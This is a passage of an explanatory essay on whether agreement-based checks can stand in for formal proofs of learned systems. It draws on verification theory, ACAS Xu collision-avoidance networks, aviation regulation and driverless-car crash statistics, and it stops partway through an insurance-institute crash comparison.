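# Whether empirical cross-validation can substitute for formal verification of learned AI systems

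## Proof and agreement as two kinds of evidence

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules somebody wrote down. Image classifiers, modern weather models and chatbots are examples. There are two broad ways to show that such a system works. One is formal verification, which is a mathematical proof, usually found and checked by another program, that the system meets a precise requirement on every input in a stated set. The other is to compare the system's outputs with another source of answers to the same question, such as measurements, a simulation, a second model or a panel of experts, and see how often they agree. People in some fields call this cross-validation. Proofs are hard to obtain for large systems and comparisons are easy to make, so it is important to know when a comparison can substitute for a proof.

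### One network, two claims

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the weights of a tiny network that takes in two numbers and returns one. For the inputs 3 and 2 it returns 3.049. For 4 and 9 it returns 9.026, and for 4 and 93 it returns 92.79. Bollig remarks only that it is unclear what the network computes, but it looks very much like something trained to return the larger of its two inputs. Suppose that it is, and that an engineer wants to use it on numbers between 0 and 100, counting any output more than 1 away from the larger input as a failure. The engineer could make either of two claims:

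- The network never fails on any pair of numbers in that range.
- The network fails less than once in N uses.

All three outputs are consistent with both claims, but the first claim is false because the weights give 107.9 for the inputs 100 and 0. Working through the weights over the whole range shows that the network fails only when the first number is large and the second is close to zero. These failures make up 3.2% of the possible pairs, so if all pairs are equally likely, the network fails about once in 31 uses. Three tests on randomly chosen pairs would miss the problem nine times out of ten, and a hundred would miss it about 4% of the time.

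Neither claim is complete without an input domain, the set of inputs it is about. Rule out pairs whose second number is less than a tenth of the first, and the network never fails at all; its worst miss is 0.69. The rate claim also depends on how often each input turns up. An accountant who mostly enters a large number and a zero will see failures all day. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the rate as a sum over inputs:

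failure rate = Σₓ O(x) · (1 if the output for x is wrong, 0 if it is right)

Here O(x) is the probability that input x comes up in use. The result is the chance of failure on a random use, which the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also defines.

The rate claim can be very demanding in practice. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a regulator fix an acceptable failure probability and an input domain in advance, and that the developer then show by sampling that the system stays under the limit. Its example is a car's automatic emergency brake, to which it applies aviation's limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. The paper describes the procedure but reports no measured failure rate. Its bound, Hoeffding's inequality, requires more than 10¹⁸ sampled images to reduce the margin of error to one in a billion at 99% confidence.

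A proof can support either a claim of "never" or a claim of "less than once in N". The 3.2% failure rate above, for example, was computed directly from the weights, without any sampling. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method of this kind, which computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe when the inputs follow a known distribution. Tests can refute "never" with a single counterexample, an input on which the system breaks its requirement, but they can establish it only when the inputs are few enough to try them all.

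### What goes into a proof

A formal verification has four ingredients: a system, an input domain, a property and a trusted base. The first three fit on one line. If f is the function that the network computes, X the input domain and ψ the property, the thing to prove is:

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines the problem this way and adds that, in practice, verification programs search instead for a counterexample, an x in X that violates the property. Showing that none exists proves the property.

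The property and the input domain together make up the specification, a precise statement of what the system must do and for which inputs. The toy network's specification takes one sentence, but nobody can write one for most learned systems. Bollig points out that anyone who could define mathematically which pictures show a dog would probably not need a network to recognise dogs. Researchers therefore prove properties that they can state, most often that small changes to a given input leave its label the same. This property is useful, but a classifier also has it if it labels a dog as a cat and no small change alters that label. Full specifications exist for some well-defined computations. In *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing*, Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) trained networks to recover a sparse vector (a list of numbers that are mostly zero) from fewer measurements than it has entries.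 For vectors of up to 50 entries, an automated verifier proved that networks of this kind always recover the vector correctly.

The verifier can itself go wrong, by accepting something false or by failing to accept something true. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and as complete if it declares every true property true. Either is easy to achieve without the other. A verifier may return "unknown", and one that always does so is sound but useless. A verifier that searches for counterexamples for a while and declares the property true if it finds none, much as testing does, is complete but not sound. As Szász and colleagues note, this procedure never rejects a true property.

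The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean: the specification, the model of the world, the checking program, and the hardware. Verifiers reason about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds, and Szász and colleagues prove that a guarantee about the exact network need not hold for the deployed one. Rounding makes the order of operations matter. In double-precision arithmetic that rounds downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. The trusted base also includes the verifier's own code. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) presents a formal proof that the core of one verification tool always finishes and is sound, provided the outside verifiers it calls are correct. This makes the trusted base smaller, but it still includes those outside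 verifiers.

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) make the general point that a guarantee that holds for a model also holds for the real system if the assumptions connecting the two are true. They collected 423 such assumptions from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery. The papers rarely stated any assumptions about the neural networks involved, and an assumption has to be stated before anyone can test it.

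### Checking outputs instead of the system

Sometimes a quick check can catch each bad output as it appears, so nothing about the learned system itself needs to be proved. For the toy network, a line of ordinary code could compare the output with both inputs and replace it whenever it is more than 1 off. The combined system never fails, whatever the network does. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, builds safeguards of this type, called shields, to prevent collisions in simulated cars. A shield can also be built into a network. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes layers that give zero probability to any output that might violate a constraint. The proof must then cover the shield and the information it uses. Part of Cano Córdoba's thesis concerns shields that still work when their observations arrive late.

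Checking each output only helps with properties that a single input and output can settle, such as whether a sorted list is in order and contains the original numbers. It can't show whether an image label would have stayed the same after a small change to the picture, because that depends on outputs the system never produced. It also can't show, before deployment, how often the system's outputs will fail the check.

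### Two meanings of cross-validation

In statistics and machine learning, cross-validation is a form of held-out test, which is a test on data kept out of training. The k-fold version splits the data into k parts, trains on all but one and measures the error on the part left out. It repeats this for each part and averages the results to estimate the error on more data from the same source. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary linear regression this average estimates the average error of models fitted to other samples from the same population, rather than the error of the model at hand. The usual error bars are also too narrow, because each data point is used for both training and testing. In one simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

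Chemists who measure drug concentrations use "cross-validation" to mean something else. ICH's *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022), an international guideline for drug development, requires cross validation when a study combines data from two methods or two laboratories. Both measure the same samples, including at least 30 from the study if available, and the analysts look for a consistent difference between the results. The discussion below is mainly about comparison with a different method, called a cross-check here. Held-out tests are included as another kind of empirical evidence. The reference in a comparison is whatever supplies the other set of answers.

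Under the guideline, the chemists compare methods that have each already passed a full validation with samples of known concentration. They use agreement to relate two sets of results that they have other grounds to trust.

A cross-check also has limited resolution. Levy and Perl compared the sampling method they recommend with an exact count of failures on networks of about 300 neurons. The results differed by less than 1%, and sampling took under 16 minutes while the exact count took hours. This is a good result for small networks, but agreement to within one percentage point, which seems to be what they mean, cannot distinguish a failure rate of one in a billion from one in a thousand.

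### How much an agreement is worth

Suppose that a system gives an answer and the reference agrees. Bayes's rule gives the effect on the odds that the answer is right:

odds after agreement = odds before × P(agree if right) / P(agree if wrong)

The strength of agreement as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which a reference agrees with right answers divided by the rate at which it agrees with wrong ones. Suppose an answer has a prior probability of 0.9 of being right, or odds of 9 to 1, and the reference agrees with right answers 98% of the time. If it agrees with wrong answers 2% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 49, the odds become 441 to 1, and the probability rises to about 0.998. If it agrees with wrong answers 50% of the time, the ratio is 1.96 and the probability reaches only about 0.946. The second reference provides weaker evidence even though it agrees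 with the system more often overall, 93% of the time against 88%.

A reference can agree with a wrong answer by coincidence, but this is unlikely when there are many ways to be wrong. The greater worry is a shared error, which the system and its reference both make for the same reason. They may have learned from the same data or rest on the same bad assumption. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) warns of this risk when AI agents review each other's work, because two models with the same prompts, tools, data sources and organisational incentives provide redundancy but no real separation.

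Shared errors limit how strongly agreement can support the claim that a system is right. If the reference makes the same error in a fraction s of the cases where the system is wrong, then P(agree if wrong) is at least s, and the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/s. Adding references that share those errors does not raise this limit. With s at one half and a prior of 0.9 that the system is right, the probability that it is right cannot exceed 0.947, however many such references agree.

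More agreement can even make a conclusion less likely to be true. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, consider a police identity parade. From earlier experiments, they estimate that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then add a 1% chance that the parade is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. On these figures, starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 59% with ten, because perfect agreement among ten fallible witnesses probably means that the parade is biased.

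The same formula applies to a proof. If the verifier is sound and the rest of the trusted base works correctly, the chance of proving a false property is zero, so the likelihood ratio is infinite. If the trusted base might be faulty, the ratio is finite, and its size depends on how likely the fault is. A proof still differs from an agreement in scope, since it covers every input in the domain, while an agreement covers only the one answer that somebody compared.

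Seven cases follow. In aircraft collision avoidance, a simulation, a lookup table and a proof can be compared. For driverless cars, the evidence is miles driven, which bears directly on claims of the form "less than once in N". Weather forecasters can check a learned model against new measurements every day, and against the laws of physics. An experiment with twenty-seven independently written programs tested whether separate authors make separate mistakes, and panels of language models used as judges raise the same question about learned systems. AI-written proofs test how much a machine check settles. The last case is the safety testing of large language models, for which no proof is available.

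## Aircraft collision avoidance: simulation, lookup table and proof

Researchers have tested many neural network verifiers on the same 45 small networks, which advise a drone how to turn when another aircraft comes near. The networks come from research on ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems for uncrewed aircraft. They make a good test case because they only had to reproduce a table that already held an answer for every situation. Researchers have used simulation, comparison with a reference and proof to check nearly the same system.

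### From a table to 45 networks

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* how the ACAS Xu table was made. The designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a probabilistic model in which each action changes the odds of what happens next. A program then computed a score for every action in every situation, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of needless alerts.

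Seven numbers describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system can issue five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is necessary, and the other four are left or right turns at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Once a second, the system looks up a score for each advisory in the current situation and issues the advisory with the highest score.

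The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian and colleagues worked from a version 180 times smaller, which still covered 120 million situations and took up over 2 gigabytes. They wanted something under 120 megabytes that would run on older certified hardware, so they trained a network to approximate the table. The network took up 2.4 megabytes, and its advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of situations, but it was 50 times slower than the table. To recover the speed, they replaced it with 45 networks of about 11,000 parameters each, one for every combination of nine values of the time to lost separation and five previous advisories, so that only one small network runs at a time.

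The collisions described below happened in simulations of networks of this kind, which compress an early prototype. They did not involve the certified ACAS Xu logic, which still consists of tables.

### Millions of simulated encounters

Julian and colleagues tested the table and the large network in 1.5 million simulated encounters with varied geometry and noisy sensors. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.546 in 10,000 with the table and 1.272 in 10,000 with the network trained to copy it, or roughly 232 near collisions against 191. They attribute the network's lower rate to interpolation, because the network varies smoothly between grid points while the table jumps from one to the next. In one encounter the network's alert came seven seconds before the table's, and the aircraft missed each other.

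Some of the networks' disagreements with the table were improvements and others were not, so agreement with the table alone does not measure success. A later simulation of 10 million encounters exposed a fault in the first set of 45 small networks, which had 25% more near collisions than an updated table. Julian and colleagues found two causes. The table's scores contained a sudden jump that a continuous network could not reproduce, and the training had ignored adjustments that the working system makes to the scores before using them. After both problems were fixed, simulation confirmed the repair. The networks had 1.451 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.472 for the table, although they reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often.

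Engineers usually judge such simulations by whether the risk of collision falls compared with having no system. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that this measure does not distinguish near collisions the system failed to prevent from those it caused. Suppose that 1,000 encounters in a million would end in a near collision without the system, and 100 do with it. The risk has fallen by 90% whether the system failed to resolve all 100 or caused 40 of them by intervening when the aircraft would otherwise have passed safely.

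The result also depends on which encounters the simulation includes and how often. Julian and colleagues stated that simulating millions of states cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and they suggested formal verification as the next step.

### Proofs about a single output

They had in mind the verifier Reluplex, which turns a network into a system of equations. Its developers checked ten properties on ACAS Xu networks. One requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone.

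A proof of this property covers only one run of one network. It does not establish whether the turn is in the right direction or what happens a second later, when the geometry has changed and a different network may be in use because the previous advisory is different. The property also leaves out the drone's motion, so a slow drone may turn exactly as instructed and still be unable to get out of the way.

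A collision results from a long series of advisories and the physics of flight. One collision that Bak and Tran found came at the end of a 159-second flight, with a new advisory every second. Every one of those advisories could satisfy a list of sensible-looking properties and the flight could still be unsafe. Engineers call properties of a single output open-loop, and claims that include the aircraft's response and the next decision closed-loop.

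### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran attempted the closed-loop proof. They tried to show that if the aircraft start more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range, they never end up less than 500 feet apart with no vertical separation. The input domain included every angle, drone speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200.

Their assumptions favored the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone keeps its own speed and follows every advisory exactly and immediately. Real flights are messier, so a proof under these assumptions would be only a start, though a collision would be hard to excuse.

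The method relies on rounding. Before each run of a network, the system replaces the positions, speeds and heading with values from a grid. Only finitely many inputs can then reach the networks, and it is enough to run the networks on those inputs, without any reasoning about the layers inside. The search then goes backwards in time:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small cells. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, this makes 1,267,200 cells, counting the five possible advisories in force and whether the aircraft are flying level or converging in height.
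2. For each cell, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the turn that the drone was making.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier situations, and keep only the ones in which they really do command that turn.
4. Repeat from the situations that remain. If none remain, no flight can end in that cell. If the trail leads back beyond 60,760 feet, the search has found a complete flight from out of range to collision.

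Bak and Tran prove that this procedure is sound for the system with rounded inputs. When the procedure finds a collision, they replay the flight on the original networks without rounding. If the original networks avoid the collision, they make the grid finer and search again. They end with either a proof for the rounded system or a counterexample for the original one.

They usually found a counterexample in less than a minute, and the original networks failed on it too. In one case, the system commanded a turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get clear. Starting the turn earlier might fix this. In a worse case, a fast intruder was coming up behind a drone that was already moving out of its path, and the system turned the drone back into that path. There would have been no collision without the system, and a total risk figure can hide this kind of failure.

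In the 159-second flight, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, when the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These values are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran regard this jump as a likely cause of the collision.

Because slow drones and fast intruders caused many of the failures, they tried again with drone speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof succeeded for the version with rounded inputs, taking 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. When they tried speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second.

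The successful proof applies only to the rounded version, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would have to fly with the rounding in place. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second cover more than twice the width of the danger zone in that time, and Bak and Tran say that an extension to continuous time would have to enlarge the sets of states to allow for this. Almost all of the speed range in the proof lies above the limit in the published standard for ACAS Xu, which is 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second, according to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*.

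The system can be safe at lower speeds if the two aircraft fly at similar speeds. With the drone fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, the method proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. An earlier proof at those speeds, for smaller networks in a simplified system, took 227 processor-hours, although the earlier method can also account for sensor errors and pilot delay.

### What random simulation would have found

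Bak and Tran also measured how well ordinary simulation finds these collisions. They drew starting conditions at random from the whole operating range, kept the same ideal assumptions, and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for each of two settings.

In level flight, a batch of 1.5 million simulations contained 17.07 collisions on average, so a tester running one batch would almost certainly have learned that the system was unsafe. With the aircraft converging in height, the average was 0.07, or about seven collisions in 150 million simulations, so a single batch would have had about a 93% chance of containing no collisions.

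The random runs also gave a misleading picture of where the danger lay:

| | Fastest drone in any collision, 150 million random runs | Drone speed in a collision found by working backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Level flight | 452.3 ft/s | 881.6 ft/s |
| Converging in height | 343.0 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

Collisions were possible at drone speeds well above 500 feet per second, but an engineer who had only the left-hand column might have concluded that the system was safe for any drone faster than that. Intruder speeds were similarly misleading. The slowest intruder in any random level-flight collision was flying at 927.6 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390.1.

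None of these frequencies is an accident rate. Bak and Tran gave every speed and angle equal weight, whereas some are more common than others in real traffic, and most aircraft that start more than ten miles apart on random headings would never have met anyway. For the same reason, their 17 collisions cannot be compared with the roughly 200 in Julian and colleagues' 1.5 million encounters, which also included sensor noise and used different geometry. A system could have a low accident rate in realistic traffic and still fail in the ways Bak and Tran describe, and someone deciding whether to allow drones into busy airspace would want to know both.

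### Storing the disagreements

The backward search tested the networks, not the table they compress. If the table is good and the compression caused the problem, one remedy is to find and correct every place where the network differs from the table.

An average agreement rate is a poor guide to how much correction a network needs. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 networks with ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables 92% to 99% of the time where the table entry was "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of the time where it was a turn. Most of the table covers situations that require no action, so a network can score well overall and still be unreliable when a turn is necessary.

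Part of the gap may arise because the networks were probably trained on a coarser table than the one they were tested against. Boniol and colleagues' five tables cover nearly 90 million situations each, about 450 million in total, while Julian and colleagues trained on 120 million. Julian and colleagues' large network reproduced 90% to 94% of the turning advisories in its own training table.

In this field, a safety net is a stored list of the inputs on which the network doesn't match the table, along with the table's answers. When the system runs, it checks the list first and uses the network only if the input isn't there. The combination always matches the table, however poor the network is. A worse network makes the list longer, so the agreement rate affects how much storage the system needs but not how safe it is.

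Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed the idea in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They divided the range of inputs into boxes whose edges lie on the table's grid lines. For each box, they used a verifier to try to prove that every advisory the network could give inside it was consistent with the table. They stored the table's entries for any box where the proof failed or the result was inconclusive. Their study covered 304,000 boxes, with both speeds fixed and the two aircraft already at the same height.

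Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), took a simpler route. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored the ones that came out wrong. They did this for two open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents, which are simplified versions of early ACAS X prototypes. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. This table gives the results of both studies, with the earlier figures as Christensen and colleagues report them:

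| System | Domain checked | Agreement with the table | Networks | Stored entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damour and colleagues, layers of equal width | 304,000 boxes | 95.4% | 122 MB | 162 kB |
| Damour and colleagues, narrowing layers | 304,000 boxes | 95.8% | 218 MB | 39 kB |
| Christensen and colleagues, HCAS | 2.2 million grid points | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| Christensen and colleagues, VCAS | 36.5 million grid points | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

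A MiB is about 5% more than a megabyte. The 122 megabytes in the first row is puzzling because those networks have 50 units per layer, and Boniol and colleagues give a size of about 53 kilobytes for one ACAS Xu network with layers of that width. The figure may include a great many networks, or the unit may be wrong.

The DLR systems take up 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS in total. Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table needs and report savings of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But the full table covers far more situations than HCAS or VCAS. A fairer comparison is with a plain list that stores the advisory for each grid point in one byte, which would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Each list is smaller than the corresponding safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate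 that tighter packing would reduce the VCAS system to 20 MiB, a modest saving over the 35 MiB list. They say that a full-scale version would be considerably larger, and they present their work as a demonstration of the method.

The DLR system used the same data for training, validation and testing. This would normally be a serious mistake, but it is harmless here because the grid is finite and the test covers all of it, so there are no unseen inputs on which the network could do worse. The test therefore amounts to a proof that the system matches the table at every grid point.

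### Boxes and grid points

Real aircraft fly between grid points. The HCAS grid has distances of 25,000 and 30,000 feet but none in between, and bearings every 9 degrees. Checking the network at those points does not show what it would do at 27,000 feet.

Christensen and colleagues deal with this by moving each real input to the nearest grid point before using it, so the network only runs on inputs they have checked. Advice worked out for 25,000 feet may still be wrong at 27,000. That depends on how finely the designers spaced the grid, not on the network.

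The box method needs no such rounding, because a proof for a box covers every point inside it. But it depends on a verifier that can handle infinitely many inputs, and a fault in the verifier could invalidate the proof. The grid method only requires running the network, but the check must use the same network and arithmetic as the aircraft, because different numerical rounding on the avionics computer could reverse the order of two nearly equal scores. Repeating the check on the hardware used in flight solves this problem.

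### When the table is wrong

All of this assumes the table is correct. Christensen and colleagues call it the formal ground truth, which it is for judging whether the compression is faithful. But the table may itself contain errors, so a faithful compression does not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid each other.

A safety net reproduces the table's errors exactly. The combined system agrees with the table with probability 1, whether the table's advice is dangerous or good. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the agreement is no evidence about whether the advice is safe, however many grid points are checked.

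The tables do seem to contain mistakes. Julian and colleagues found that their table too often declared an encounter clear before it was over and then had to alert again, and they switched to a corrected version. The network also outperformed the table in some encounters, which suggests that the table was wrong there. More recently, Boniol and colleagues tested the ten properties from the Reluplex work on their five tables. Four failed on at least one table, and each failure could be confirmed by looking up a specific situation in the table. Researchers had previously verified several of these properties on a few of the networks.

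When the lookup table violates a property, either one could be at fault. A property such as "the system commands a turn when the intruder is straight ahead" is a human judgement about good behaviour, and a table that violates it may produce better behaviour. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the ground truth should be the table or a higher-level statement of what pilots and engineers expect. Either way, if the property and the table conflict, a proof that a network satisfies the property and exact agreement with the table cannot both count as evidence of safety. Searching whole flights for collisions would be more informative, because everyone agrees that a collision is a failure. Bak and Tran's method only requires running the controller, so it should work on a table as well as on a network.

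Boniol and colleagues could test the tables so thoroughly because they had compressed them without any error. They used a binary decision diagram, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts are merged. They wrote each situation as 30 bits, and each question checks one bit. Neighbouring situations usually call for the same advice, so large parts of the chart could be merged. The chart's size also depends heavily on the order of the questions. For one table, reordering them cut the chart from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

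Each diagram takes 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes, compared with 944 for each table. The five diagrams together take about 12 megabytes, well within the 120 that Julian and colleagues were aiming for. The diagrams are smaller partly because they store only advisories, while the tables store scores, but even a plain list of advisories would take about 90 megabytes per table. Boniol and colleagues checked the final program against every table entry and found no differences. They can also test a property simply by combining the diagram with another that describes violations. If the result is empty, the property holds at every grid point.

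For a single intruder, the diagram removes much of the original reason for using a network, which was to save memory. It saves enough memory without introducing errors that someone has to find and store. The networks are still smaller, at about half a megabyte per table, but only before adding a safety net.

Without the scores, the diagrams cannot handle several nearby intruders, because ACAS Xu combines the scores for each intruder to choose one advisory. Julian and colleagues explain that the system also uses the scores to allow for imperfect sensors, by averaging them over several possible positions of the intruder. The DLR networks also lack the scores, because they learned only which advisory is best. So "100% agreement with the table" means agreement about the top advisory for one intruder in a known position, which is less than the full system requires.

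### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union's aviation safety agency set out its approach in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The agency wants evidence that a system works reliably within a declared operational domain, which is close to what earlier sections call an input domain. Besides providing test results, developers must define the requirements, show that the training data are representative, test robustness, manage versions and connect all of this to the aircraft's safety assessment. After the system enters service, the operator must watch for declining performance and changes in the data.

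EASA's concept paper on AI gives more detailed guidance, and Christensen and colleagues single out three objectives from its second issue, published in 2024. One is to quantify a limit on how much worse a trained model may do on new inputs than on its training data, although EASA acknowledges that the limits available from statistical theory are usually too loose for large networks. The other two are to verify the trained model, and then the version that will run on the aircraft, against the requirements. Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net meets all three objectives, because a model tested on its entire domain has no new inputs to do worse on. This is their reading of the guidance, not a ruling by EASA, and it depends on the assumption that the table is the requirement.

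EASA is still developing these rules. In June it published a proposed third issue of the concept paper (EASA, 2026), which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with no human present. Comments closed on 12 August. EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments on them closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

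Industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, two bodies that set technical standards for aviation. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983, though some older papers use AS6983. The committee's slides, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report that the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and give June 2026 as the publication target. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

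The draft sets objectives for the development process, with stricter ones where a failure would do more harm, but does not require a proof that the network is correct. The slides describe safety in machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and accepted error. The committee has therefore limited the first issue to systems that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to assurance level C, on a scale where A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. A network that decides how to avoid a collision would probably rank above C and so fall outside the standard.

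EASA's conference paper also considers when checking can replace other evidence, but for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work rather than for onboard equipment. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool does need qualification, to a degree that depends on the risk. The DLR study's sweep over every grid point would count as full verification, but it is harder to call it independent because the table used to check the networks was also their only source of training data.

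## Driverless cars: miles driven as evidence

Nobody can list every situation a driverless car might meet in city traffic, and there is no table of right answers to check its driving against. Engineers can prove things about parts of its software, but no proof covers the whole vehicle on real streets. A developer can instead try to show how the car's crash rate per mile compares with that of people driving in the same places. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on how far the cars have driven.

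### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives:

p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, n trials without a failure would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3/n. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on what was known beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

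In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the bound to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

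The requirement of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, and a single death raises it to about 435 million. The test is also hard to pass, because a fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of none. A fleet ten times safer would pass about 74% of the time. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of just setting an upper limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths.

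Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not demonstrate safety before the cars reached the public. Waymo's fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million miles in less than 16 months. But these are miles of commercial service, so the public is already exposed to the risk that the miles are supposed to measure.

For aircraft software, even a large fleet cannot log enough test hours. Showing less than one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), used a stricter example, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure. Littlewood and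 Strigini argued the same year that testing cannot support such claims, and the later paper *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites them on this point. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

Driverless cars are easier to judge because human drivers crash often. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving is one per 3.7 million hours, about 270 times the rate of one per billion hours. Injuries are more common still, so a fleet can record enough of them to compare its rate with that of human drivers.

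### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo publishes such a comparison on its Safety Impact page. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages on that page. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the counts, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

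| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The reductions vary a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. Rear-end collisions fell much less, from 169 to 88. Many of those 88 probably happened when another driver hit a Waymo from behind, which the Waymo can do little to prevent.

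The human figures come from police crash records and traffic counts for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police, whereas companies must report every crash that allegedly hurt someone. If this means dividing by 0.68, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% without the correction, instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries and airbags aren't corrected this way, which probably biases them somewhat against Waymo.

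With only three serious crashes, one more would raise the count by a third. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and it marks a crash as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication.

### An independent count

The company that makes the cars did this analysis itself, although it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and releases the data for others to check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers.

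They started from the crash reports that operators must file with the federal government, covering July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, incidents on private property and cases where the car wasn't driving itself, they had 736 crashes, most of them trivial. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, rather than estimating how many human crashes go unreported. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes.

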